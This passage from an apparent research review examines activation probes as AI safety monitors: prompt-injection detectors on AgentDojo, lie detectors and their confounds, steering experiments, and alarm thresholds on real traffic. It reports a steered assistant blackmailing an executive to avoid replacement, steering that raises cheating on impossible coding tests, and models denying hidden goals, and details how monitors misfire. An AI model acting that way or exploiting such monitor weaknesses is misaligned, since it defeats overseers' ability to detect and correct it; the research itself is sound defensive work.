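*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) extended this work to six open models and used matched negatives for training as well as testing. The data came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works in a simulated bank, office workspace, Slack chat or travel site. The agent calls tools and reads their outputs, some of which contain an injection. A probe uses the activation at the last token before the agent's reply to predict whether the latest tool output contained an injection.

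In the standard evaluation, the negatives are other moments from attacked runs. Besides the injection, they differ from the positives in where they fall in the conversation and how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers, four for position and three for length. Without access to the model, it reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in the applications it was trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The probes reached 0.97 to 1.00, so the evaluation could show little about whether they detected anything beyond position and length.

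The study then compared each attack with harmless controls at the same point of the same task:

- A clean twin is the same moment in a run without the injection. In a check on four models, 85% to 89% of the pairs were identical token for token apart from the injection.
- A harmless look-alike has the formatting of an injection, but contains an ordinary notice, for example that a meeting has moved.
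- A harmless instruction is a plain request to a human reader, such as to bring a laptop to a workshop.

The seven-number classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 against clean twins. The standard probes did better, with a median of 0.87, which shows that they responded partly to the injection itself. But at the default threshold of 0.5, they also flagged most of the harmless controls.

Kale and Vishwanath next added look-alikes and clean runs, including the twins, to the training negatives. They also added injections without special formatting to the positives, so that formatting alone would not predict the label. The table gives medians over the six models, and all metrics except the AUROC use the default threshold.

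| | Seen applications: standard probe | Seen applications: matched negatives | New applications: standard probe | New applications: matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes flagged | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Unformatted injections flagged | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| AUROC of injections against clean twins | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

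The new probe also used a different training method. A probe trained with that method on the standard data still flagged 59% of twins and 95% of look-alikes in seen applications. So the method accounts for about a third of the improvement on twins. The change in data accounts for the rest, and for nearly all of the improvement on look-alikes.

Each kind of negative mainly reduced false alarms from its own confound. With the method and layer held fixed, adding only twins cut false alarms from 57% to 22% on twins, but only from 96% to 89% on look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes cut them to 37% on twins and 12% on look-alikes, and adding both cut them to 16% and 9%. Adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation still left 45% of twins flagged. Extra negatives therefore help much more when they share the confound with the positives.

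The rebuilt probe still relied on shortcuts. It flagged a third of the harmless instructions in applications it had seen, a kind of negative missing from its training data. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other formats that the probe had seen only in attacks, it flagged 49% of them, down from 92% without the matched data. AgentDojo also reuses attacker accounts within an application, so the probe may have recognized some attacks by an account number or email address.

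Detection was weaker in new applications, where scores were lower overall. As a result, the rebuilt probe flagged only 58% of unformatted injections at the default threshold. Results also varied by model. With thresholds that flagged 5% of clean twins, the rebuilt probe caught 82% of attacks on Gemma-4-31B, compared with 30% for the standard probe, but on Qwen3.5-9B it caught only 31%, compared with 23%. On the two Nemotron models, it caught slightly fewer attacks than the standard probe. With a threshold set on the new application's normal traffic, the standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the rebuilt probe caught 74%.

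A classifier that used only word counts from the latest tool output also benefited from the same data. It separated the formatted attacks from their twins at least as well as the rebuilt probe did, although its threshold carried over poorly to new applications. Passing a matched test therefore doesn't show that a probe has found anything that couldn't be learned from the text alone.

### What lie detectors detect

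*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception, and a chat-format version of one of them. Three models answered factual questions as an ordinary assistant and as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as the ordinary assistant. It is debatable whether playing a character counts as lying, but the user receives the same false statement either way.

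Most of the probes did well on Llama 3.3 70B at first, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But every true answer followed the ordinary assistant's system prompt (the instructions at the start of a conversation) and every false one followed a character's, so a probe could separate them by the prompt alone. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore put both answers after the character's prompt. They also built three tests in which a suspected confound points the opposite way from the truth:

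- Likelihood is how probable the model finds an answer. A game rewards wrong answers for many rounds, until the model is more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.
- Persona belief is what the character thinks. The prompt describes someone who privately believes something false, but leaves open whether the reply should agree.
- Compliance is obedience to an instruction. The correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong one follows it. If the rule requires square brackets, the answers to 7 + 6 are (13) and [11].

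A probe that tracks the confound instead of the truth will have an AUROC near 0 on such a test. The table shows four of the earlier probes and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the training data contrast | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
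| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest and dishonest replies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus "forced-opposite" questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Compliance was the most common confound. Eight of the nine earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39 on that test. The ninth scored 0.956, but with separate prompts it mostly ranked true and false answers the wrong way round (0.196).

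Adding forced-opposite questions to the training data was the change that helped. For these questions, the system prompt instructs the model to answer a yes-or-no question incorrectly, such as answering "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers, labeled by whether they are true. The obedient answer is the more probable one but is false, whereas probable ordinary statements are usually true, so neither obedience nor probability reliably predicts the label.

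The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to break those links. The character test is better evidence because the training data contained no such characters. On two Gemma models, the new probe scored at least 0.900 with both separate and shared prompts. None of the earlier probes did so on all three models.

Passing the three confound tests did not rule out other confounds. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that uses "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.990 on all three, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Nobody has yet identified the confound responsible for the low score.

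### Honest talk about deception

Deception probes can also respond to deception as a topic. Kale and Vishwanath cite an earlier probe that fired on conversations related to deception even when the reply was honest. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a probe built from generic honest and dishonest instructions flagged many harmless pieces of fiction as deceptive. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model instructed to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. They suggest the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe built from instructions about outright lying classified the same answer correctly.

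A matched pair for testing a deception direction keeps the question and the role fixed and changes only whether the reply is honest. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) used such pairs, comparing deceptive and truthful responses to the same example. Its detector almost perfectly separated truthful responses from deception that a prompt had requested, but barely separated them from unprompted deception. The detector may have responded partly to the instruction, although unprompted lies may also be subtler. More varied training data may help. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues balanced their training data for length and number of messages. Their best probe distinguished identical denials of a hidden goal, false for one model and true for another, with an AUROC of 0.995.

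### The painkiller dose

Matched texts can also support a direction's name. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which changing one number changes how alarming the situation is. In one message, a user says they have taken some amount of Tylenol for back pain. The researchers varied the dose from safe to dangerous, kept the rest nearly constant, and found that the scores on their emotion vectors changed with the dose.

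A more detailed test used two versions of a message in which the user says they feel great and the pain is gone, then asks for help getting more. The versions differed only in the dose, which was 1,000 or 8,000 mg. The "terrified" score was higher for the larger dose, and the gap was largest just before the assistant's reply. Both messages contain the same cheerful words, so emotional wording can't explain the gap. The digit alone is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap appeared clearly only in later layers, where the model had combined the number with its context.

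The vector could still represent danger or medical emergencies instead of fear. Messages where a larger number is reassuring, such as the months of savings someone has left, can help rule out a general response to large numbers. To separate fear from danger, a researcher would need a dangerous situation where nobody is afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues also compared statements about feeling an emotion with statements about not feeling it. At the emotion word, both statements had similar scores in early layers, but the negated statement's score fell to nearly zero in late layers. That drop would not occur if the vector only matched words.

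### Relabeling, rebuilding or restricting a direction

A direction that fails a matched test may still be useful, but not under its old name without some change.

If the direction tracks something else, the quickest remedy is to relabel it. Li and colleagues accept that their probe distinguishes clean screenshots from ones with this kind of attack, but not that it detects malicious content. They also reject the claim that the probe ignores content, because malicious banners usually scored higher than ordinary instructions. The new label is also a hypothesis and needs to be tested with its own matched pairs.

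Rebuilding the direction with matched negatives makes sense when the original concept matters. The new direction needs testing on confounds and formats absent from its training data, or the test will show only that it has learned the exceptions. Its recall also needs rechecking, since the rebuilt injection probes missed more attacks at the default threshold in new applications. If one direction can't cover the whole concept, several narrower ones may work better. Natarajan and colleagues found that the best specialized probe for each dataset beat the generic probe by an average of 0.108 in AUROC, while the best single probe beat it by 0.032. The 0.108 gain is optimistic because they picked each specialized probe after seeing its results.

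The third option is to use the direction only where the confound doesn't vary. Jayabahu's ally-trained probe read the true bit correctly as long as an ally was asking. Similarly, a lie detector that fails when the model plays a character might still work for an assistant that always has the same system prompt. The operator would have to recognize the excluded cases in live traffic, because users can ask for a role-play in the middle of any conversation.

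## Testing whether the direction also affects behavior

A direction can score high on the right passages and pass every matched test without influencing what the model writes. To show that a "desperate" direction makes a model cheat, researchers have to change the activations along that direction and measure whether the model's rate of cheating changes.

### Readable but unused, and the reverse

In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, a probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals identified the true bit perfectly. Adding the probe's direction to the activations, in 1,000 conversations with rivals at each strength, produced no consistent trend in how often the model told the truth as the strength increased. But the added vectors were small, at most 8.6% of the typical activation length. Without them, the model never told rivals the truth, so the test could only have detected an increase.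 The result is therefore only weak evidence that the direction doesn't affect the model's behavior.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives one reason why steering can fail although the concept is present. It approximates the effect of adding a vector d to an activation h as

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

where C applies the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for the next word, directly to an earlier layer. If C(d) favors the relevant words, steering shifts the output toward them. If it favors unrelated words, the results are unpredictable. Some concepts were present in earlier layers, but steering toward them worked only in late ones.

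This approximation skips the layers in between, but some directions affect the output through those layers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as giving a word's opposite. With some of these vectors, the model gave the right answer over 90% of the time, even though the direct readout did not recover it at any layer. A small trained network recovered the answer in five of ten such cases, and no decoder recovered it in the other five. The paper did not test whether the vectors detect a concept in text, but it shows that a poor readout doesn't rule out a strong effect on behavior.

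### A two-dimensional example

The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best one for steering, even when both come from the same texts. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and fearful texts average 2 higher than neutral ones on the first and 1 higher on the second. Within each class, the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

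The difference of means is (2, 1). A good detector gives the first number less weight because it is so noisy. The best one, called the Fisher discriminant, divides each difference by its variance, which gives (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4), or (1, 8) after rescaling. Adding a constant λ to both variances gives a range of directions between these two:

w = (2 / (4 + λ), 1 / (0.25 + λ))

| λ | Direction | AUROC | Steering effect relative to the difference of means |
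|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 8) | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 2.125 (the average variance) | about (7, 9) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Very large | (2, 1) | 0.81 | 1 |

The last column assumes that the pushes have equal length and that the model responds only to the part of a push that lies along the difference of means. The second assumption is plausible because the difference of means is how activations change when the concept appears, whereas the detector's weights also cancel noise. But if later layers used only the second number, (1, 8) would steer more than twice as strongly as (2, 1).

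### Detection and steering along one range of directions

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran this comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They computed 14 directions, ranging from the discriminant direction to the difference of means, at a layer slightly before the middle of each model. They used true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions for truthfulness and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment.

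They measured detection by AUROC on held-out texts. For truthfulness, they measured the steering effect as the change in the gap between the log-likelihoods of the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, they used the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was". A stronger push also changes things other than the target concept, so a direction could score higher just by disturbing the model more. To prevent this, they compared all directions at the same level of side effects, defined as the average change in next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences.

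Detection worked best when λ was close to the average variance, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of means, for both concepts in all three models. In a sweep over ten layers, the same ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

Directions that detected a concept well steered less strongly, and how much less depended on the texts. In the main sentiment runs, the probe used the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. For truthfulness, the steering prompt contained an instruction that the probe's text lacked. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with the same texts for the probe and for steering. The table shows the steering effect with λ set to the average variance, as a share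 of the difference-of-means effect.

| Concept | Model | Different texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

With different texts, a good sentiment detector seemed to steer nearly as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate direction did 27% to 56% better. With matched texts, the detector steered much more weakly, and the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The high value for truthfulness in Gemma is mostly due to a weaker comparison, since removing the instruction cut the effect of the difference of means from 0.56 to 0.19.

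For these two concepts, the evidence is solid that detection and steering favor different directions, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The measurements also concern likelihoods, and a direction can bring the likelihoods of two answers closer without changing which one the model gives. In corpus work, a successful search with a trained probe does little to predict how a difference-in-means vector from the same texts will steer, and successful steering with that vector does little to predict how well the probe will search. Each direction needs to be tested for both detection and steering, and it helps to score the steering prompts as well as the corpus.

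### Steering with emotion vectors and story vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether their emotion vectors influence the model's stated preferences. They showed the model two activities at a time from a list of 64, such as formatting tables or helping someone commit fraud, and asked which it preferred. They turned its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. For each emotion, they then correlated the vector's scores on the activities with these ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile".

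Next, the researchers added a vector to the model's activations on the descriptions of half the activities and had the model repeat its choices. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, each vector's correlation in the first experiment predicted its steering effect in the second (r = 0.85).

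This is good evidence that what the vectors detect in text is related to how they affect behavior, but weaker evidence that they represent 35 distinct emotions. How strongly an emotion correlated with preference depended largely on how pleasant it was (r = 0.76), so a single axis from unpleasant to pleasant could produce much of the result. The experiment also used a steering strength of 0.5 times the average activation length, at which the model's descriptions of the activities had partly lost their content. With the "blissful" vector at that strength, the model answered a question about defrauding elderly people with a reply about brightening someone's day. Some of the rise in ratings may have occurred because the model no longer accurately represented the activity.

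The correlation with preference was about the same across layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle ones. The correlation alone would not have shown which layers those were.

Scherbakov and colleagues steered 1,035 of their pairs toward both poles, with 24 neutral prompts per pair. They used strengths of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 times the average activation length at each layer in the middle third of three models. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept (c), staying on the prompt's topic (i) and fluency (f), in separate calls. The steering score is the harmonic mean,

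H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent, relevant reply that expresses the concept only weakly gets 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. At the best layer and strength for each model, the mean was 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma. Choosing the best setting can't have inflated these means much, because one setting had to serve all pairs. But they are not gains, since an unsteered reply can also express one of the poles. Llama's unsteered post about social mobility was already hopeful, for example. The same study therefore also compared each steered reply with an unsteered reply to the same prompt.

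Strong steering often damaged Qwen's text. At a strength of 0.5, 47% of its replies steered toward the second pole of a pair were highly repetitive, compared with 17% of those steered toward the first. For Gemma, the shares were 1.9% and 0.6%. When steered toward the second pole, Qwen improved most over its unsteered replies at a strength of 0.25.

### Running a steering test

A test that covers these problems has five steps:

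1. Choose the direction, layer and prompts in advance. The prompts should leave room for the concept without suggesting it.
2. Steer at several strengths with both signs, and include unsteered replies.
3. Repeat everything with random directions of equal length.
4. Have a judge rate the replies without knowing the direction, sign or strength, with separate ratings for the concept, relevance and fluency.
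5. Measure how much each direction changes the model's predictions on unrelated text.

Steering needs to be tested at several strengths because its effect may not keep rising as the strength increases. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, an assistant that faces replacement has the chance to blackmail an executive about an affair. Steering toward "angry" made blackmail most common at a strength of about 0.025. At 0.1, the assistant sometimes revealed the affair to the whole company instead, which left it nothing to threaten with. Someone who tried only the higher strength might have concluded that anger has little to do with blackmail.

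Steering tests should include random directions as a control, because steering along any direction can change a model's behavior. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model's stories toward or away from events labeled as social. At one strength, steering along a random direction lowered the frequency of these events by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with that random direction, steering toward and away from social events changed their frequency by +23.7 and −17.8 points. Compared with no steering, the changes were about +17 and −24 points, so the choice of baseline determines whether steering toward or away from social events appears to have the stronger effect.

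In a jailbreak experiment, Scherbakov and colleagues steered against directions that an attack had shifted. Qwen's average score for harmful replies fell from 0.527 to 0.079. Random directions lowered it to 0.377, a drop about a third as large. In Llama, the shifted directions lowered the score from 0.340 to 0.201, while random ones lowered it only to 0.332.

As in a corpus search, one random direction is not enough for comparison. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) steered two small Llama models along probes for four states, such as happy versus sad, and recorded how the models rated themselves on each. Only four of the eight effects were larger than the effects of all 20 random directions. Random directions of equal length can also disturb the model less than the concept direction does, so it also helps to compare directions at strengths that cause equal side effects.

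In a blind test, Martorell and Bianchi gave a judge model two replies to the same message in random order, one for each sign of the direction, and asked which better expressed the state. Across eight models and four states, the judge chose correctly in 63% to 97% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Scherbakov and colleagues, by contrast, told their judge which pole to look for. A forced choice limits the effect of a lenient judge, but it needs separate fluency ratings because two barely readable replies could otherwise count as a success.

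Ratings of the text can also miss an effect on behavior. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Increasing the steering strength along the "desperate" direction from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. The replies showed no clear signs of desperation, so a judge of emotional tone would have recorded that steering failed. The test should therefore also count the actions that the concept is supposed to cause.

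### Four combinations of reading and steering

| | Steers well | Steers badly |
|---|---|---|
| Reads well | The name has support in both uses | Possibly a good alarm, but a poor explanation of behavior |
| Reads badly | Possibly a good control, but a poor alarm | No support for the name at this layer |

A direction that reads and steers well may be only one of many that do. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* built vectors from seven kinds of prompts and found that their effects were highly correlated, although the directions sometimes differed substantially. A direction that captures a confound can also pass both the reading and steering tests. For example, a direction for general unpleasantness would score high on frightening passages and make replies more fearful, so the judge should also rate related emotions such as anger and sadness.

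If a direction detects a concept well but steers poorly, the model may still use the concept. The steering may have been too weak or applied at the wrong layer, or the direction may be a discriminant that gives little weight to what later layers respond to. The difference of means from the same texts is worth trying next. If that also fails at several layers, the concept may not drive the behavior, or its effect may depend on the input in a way that one fixed vector can't reproduce. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that errors on medical questions could be read from the activations but not corrected with fixed steering vectors.

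A direction that steers the model well but detects the concept poorly should not be used in a monitor. Some of Sadeghi and Becker's difference-of-means directions have this problem. The usual cause is that activations vary along the direction for reasons unrelated to the concept. A discriminant computed from the same texts may detect the concept much better.

If a direction fails both tests, there is no reason to keep naming it after the concept. The failure doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, because the texts used to build the direction may have been poor, or the model may represent the concept elsewhere or in a form that no single direction captures.

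### Effects that differ between examples

Steering can have a positive average effect even when it fails on many examples. For example, if it raises the log-odds of the intended answer by 2 on 60 prompts and lowers them by 1 on the other 40, the average change is +0.8, the same as if it had raised them by 0.8 on every prompt.

Reversals on this scale are common. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested steering vectors built from several kinds of prompts, with 500 evaluation examples per dataset. Every kind had a positive average effect, but 29% to 43% of examples moved in the wrong direction. On the six hardest datasets to steer, about half did. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between the positive and negative texts used to build the vector pointed in similar directions. Researchers can check this similarity before they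 steer.

Some reversals have an identifiable cause. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that much of the variation in steering's effect often depended on how the multiple-choice question presented the intended answer, even though the data used to build the vectors were balanced in this respect. A vector may therefore partly push the model toward a particular answer format.

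Steering can also have almost no effect in the cases that matter most. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models toward "unknown" on factual questions. When a model's wrong answer varied between samples, steering made it decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often. Random directions with the same side effect added 1 to 9 points on these errors, so the effect was specific to the "unknown" direction. When a model kept repeating the same wrong answer, steering added only 2 to 5 points. An average over all errors would hide the small effect on these confident errors.

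A report of a steering result should include the share of examples where steering had the opposite of the intended effect and, where possible, separate results for groups of examples chosen in advance. If the outcome is a sampled reply, each prompt needs several replies with steering and several without, because a single pair can show the opposite effect by chance.

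## Setting an alarm threshold on real traffic

A monitor needs a threshold above which it flags a conversation. AUROC doesn't help much in choosing one, because it averages over all thresholds, most of which would produce far too many false alarms. When true cases are rare, only thresholds near the top of the score range are usable, and small differences between test data and real traffic matter most there.

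### False alarms in a million conversations

Suppose an operator monitors 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are true cases, and the monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 80 true cases and about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, so one flag in 126 is correct. At two minutes per flag, reviewers would spend about 336 hours to find those 80 cases. In general,

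correct flags / false flags = (true cases / harmless conversations) × (recall / false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 12,500 for half of the flags to be correct. The table uses a constant recall of 80%, which is optimistic because a higher threshold also misses more true cases.

| False-positive rate | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
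| 1% | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 44% |

### How many harmless conversations a test needs

Confirming a low false-positive rate takes many harmless conversations. If a monitor flags none of n randomly chosen harmless conversations, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate f is about 3/n, because the probability of no false alarms, (1 − f)ⁿ, falls to 0.05 when f is about 3/n. Confirming a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes at least 3,000 conversations, and below 1 in 10,000 at least 30,000. Each false alarm in the test raises the number of conversations needed.

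| False alarms in the test | Needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 105,000 |
| 10 | 17,000 | 170,000 |

The first row is too optimistic for planning. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 2,000 conversations meets the first target, but it has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms in 3,000 conversations. For an 80% chance of passing, the operator should plan for about 21,000 conversations, or 210,000 for the stricter target if the true rate is again half the limit. The conversations must also be independent, so a thousand copies of a scripted prompt count as one conversation.

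The test conversations must be different from the ones used to set the threshold. If the operator picks the score that 10 of 10,000 conversations exceed, the measured rate is 0.1% by construction, while the true rate could easily be almost twice that. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a guarantee that needs no second sample. If a threshold flags a share q of m independent harmless examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

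false-positive rate ≤ q + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the extra term is 1.4 percentage points, so a threshold chosen for a 0.1% false-positive rate is only guaranteed to keep the rate below about 1.5%. Reducing the extra term to 0.1 points would take 1.8 million examples. The bound is loose because it covers every possible threshold at once, so counting false alarms in a fresh sample takes far fewer examples. According to the paper, controlling false positives also does not limit how many true cases the detector misses.

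A monitor that checks a conversation after every turn has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless turn independently has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, the monitor will flag about 3% of harmless 30-turn conversations. The operator should therefore set the threshold using the highest score from each harmless conversation. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) takes this approach for monitors of AI agents, using separate data to fit the probe and to set the threshold. Its guarantee requires harmless cases in deployment to come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, and this assumption is the most likely to fail.

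### A threshold that flagged nine in ten real conversations

The most extreme published failure comes from a detector that uses gradients instead of activations. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) paired the user's messages with the reply "Sure" and computed the gradient, which describes how small changes to the model's parameters would change the probability of that reply. The score was the cosine between this gradient and a fixed direction averaged over known unsafe prompts. They scored every run of three consecutive user messages and gave the conversation the highest of those scores.

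They chose the threshold with the best F1 on 537 harmful conversations and 183 harmless ones that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about topics like cooking and travel. They then applied it to 2,000 WildChat conversations.

| Harmless conversations | AUROC | Flagged at the same threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 183 synthetic | 0.98 | 8.74% |
| 2,000 from WildChat | 0.76 | 90.85% |

The threshold was lenient because three-quarters of the conversations used to set it were harmful. Flagging everything would have given an F1 of 0.85, so false alarms barely lowered the score. The synthetic conversations were also shorter, mostly two turns, while 63% of the WildChat sample had four or more user turns and so more chances to score high. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the flagged share still rose from 15% to 91% in a version that scored each conversation only once. Sheta and colleagues also found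 some jailbreak text in the WildChat sample and kept it, but it is very unlikely to account for most of the flags. The remaining explanation is that ordinary users' messages score higher on this direction than polished small talk does.

A new threshold would have helped only partly. With the threshold set to flag 10% of the WildChat conversations, the detector caught 40% of the harmful ones.

The result is relevant to concept directions because both methods compute a vector for each text, compare it with a fixed direction and apply a threshold set on one collection of texts. If all scores shift in new traffic, the threshold can fail even when every true case still scores higher than every harmless conversation. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless conversations and 3 for true cases, and the operator sets the threshold at 2.33.

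| Shift in all scores | AUROC | Harmless conversations flagged | True cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1.0% | 75% |
| +1 | 0.98 | 9.2% | 95% |
| −1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |

The downward shift is more dangerous because nobody complains about it. The alarm fires less often, which looks like an improvement, but it misses nearly two-thirds of the true cases.

The analogy with activations applies only to this mechanism. A gradient depends on the forced reply and on how the parameters affect it, whereas an activation is part of the model's ordinary processing of the text. We therefore can't use the 91% to estimate how badly an activation threshold would fail.

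### Activation probes on curated and real prompts

Activation probes have shown a similar failure. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested several detectors that use a model's internals, including a trained probe. It set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a set of instructions written by a company's employees. At those thresholds, the detectors flagged more than 5% of prompts from real users, including those in WildChat, because the Dolly prompts scored lower than the real ones. Dolly was also part of the probe's harmless reference data, so low probe scores on it are expected. An operator should not set a threshold using the same kind of text that supplied a direction's negative examples.

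Thresholds carried over better, though not exactly, between WildChat and ToxicChat, another collection of real user prompts. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested thresholds on two real sources, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. It set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 opening prompts from WildChat. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of LMSYS prompts, although both sets had been filtered in the same way. Thresholds that flagged 1% of LMSYS prompts flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat prompts.

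A linear probe caught 74 of 344 test requests with the threshold set on WildChat, but only 18 with the threshold set on LMSYS. The logs differ in language (46% of the WildChat prompts were in English, compared with 79% for LMSYS) and in how they mask personal details, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. It does show that real traffic varies between sources. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares its systems at thresholds that refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and the refusal rate on another service could be several times higher or lower.

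### The high-stakes probes

Probes trained on synthetic text don't always perform much worse on real text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples, and the probes used the activations at one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. On six outside datasets, five of them natural, the best probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916, compared with over 0.99 on synthetic test data.

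The average length of the outside texts ranged from 23 to 804 tokens, compared with 99 for the synthetic ones, and their word frequencies differed far more from the training set's than those of the synthetic test texts did. The result is good evidence that a probe can learn something general from synthetic examples.

Several differences between the studies may explain why these probes held up better than the gradient detector:

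- The training data were varied. They covered four languages, several tones and lengths, and many topics, and each high-stakes example had a similar low-stakes partner. McKenzie and colleagues also removed examples in which single words gave the answer away.
- High stakes may be an easy concept to cover. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* found that a high-stakes probe needed fewer samples than a probe for instructions.
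- The test was easier. GPT-4o labeled both the training and the test texts, and McKenzie and colleagues discarded the ones it rated as ambiguous.
- Each AUROC compared high-stakes and low-stakes texts from the same dataset, so a shift that affected a whole dataset would not have lowered it. In the gradient study, the harmful and harmless conversations came from different sources.

Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. The concept alone doesn't guarantee that a probe will work well on real conversations, since Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes probes did much worse on them.

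The high-stakes study also didn't test whether a threshold carries over. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes texts, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a classifier. In the example of a million conversations, the probe would produce 43 correct flags and 10,000 false ones. These figures assume a threshold that flags exactly 1% of the low-stakes test texts, which an operator would not know in advance. The probes' probabilities were mostly too low compared with GPT-4o's ratings, and the gap differed between datasets, so a single threshold would probably have given a different false-positive rate on each.

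The probe falsely flagged a question about picking up a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped when the word "emergency" was removed. On social media posts about mental health, it often flagged very short texts by mistake, such as "What's the schedule?" A few labeled examples from the target data helped a lot. Adding 32 improved the probes, and the synthetic examples remained useful even when 256 target examples were added.

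### Very long inputs and the Gemini probes

In the high-stakes study, averaging over all tokens worked well, while the last token's score did poorly. But the longest texts there averaged about 800 tokens, and a user can now paste a whole software project into a prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe what happened when Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained mostly on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested three changes in the input:

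- Long prompts, which combined a request with enough code to approach the model's limit of about a million tokens. The ordinary ones averaged over 900,000 tokens.
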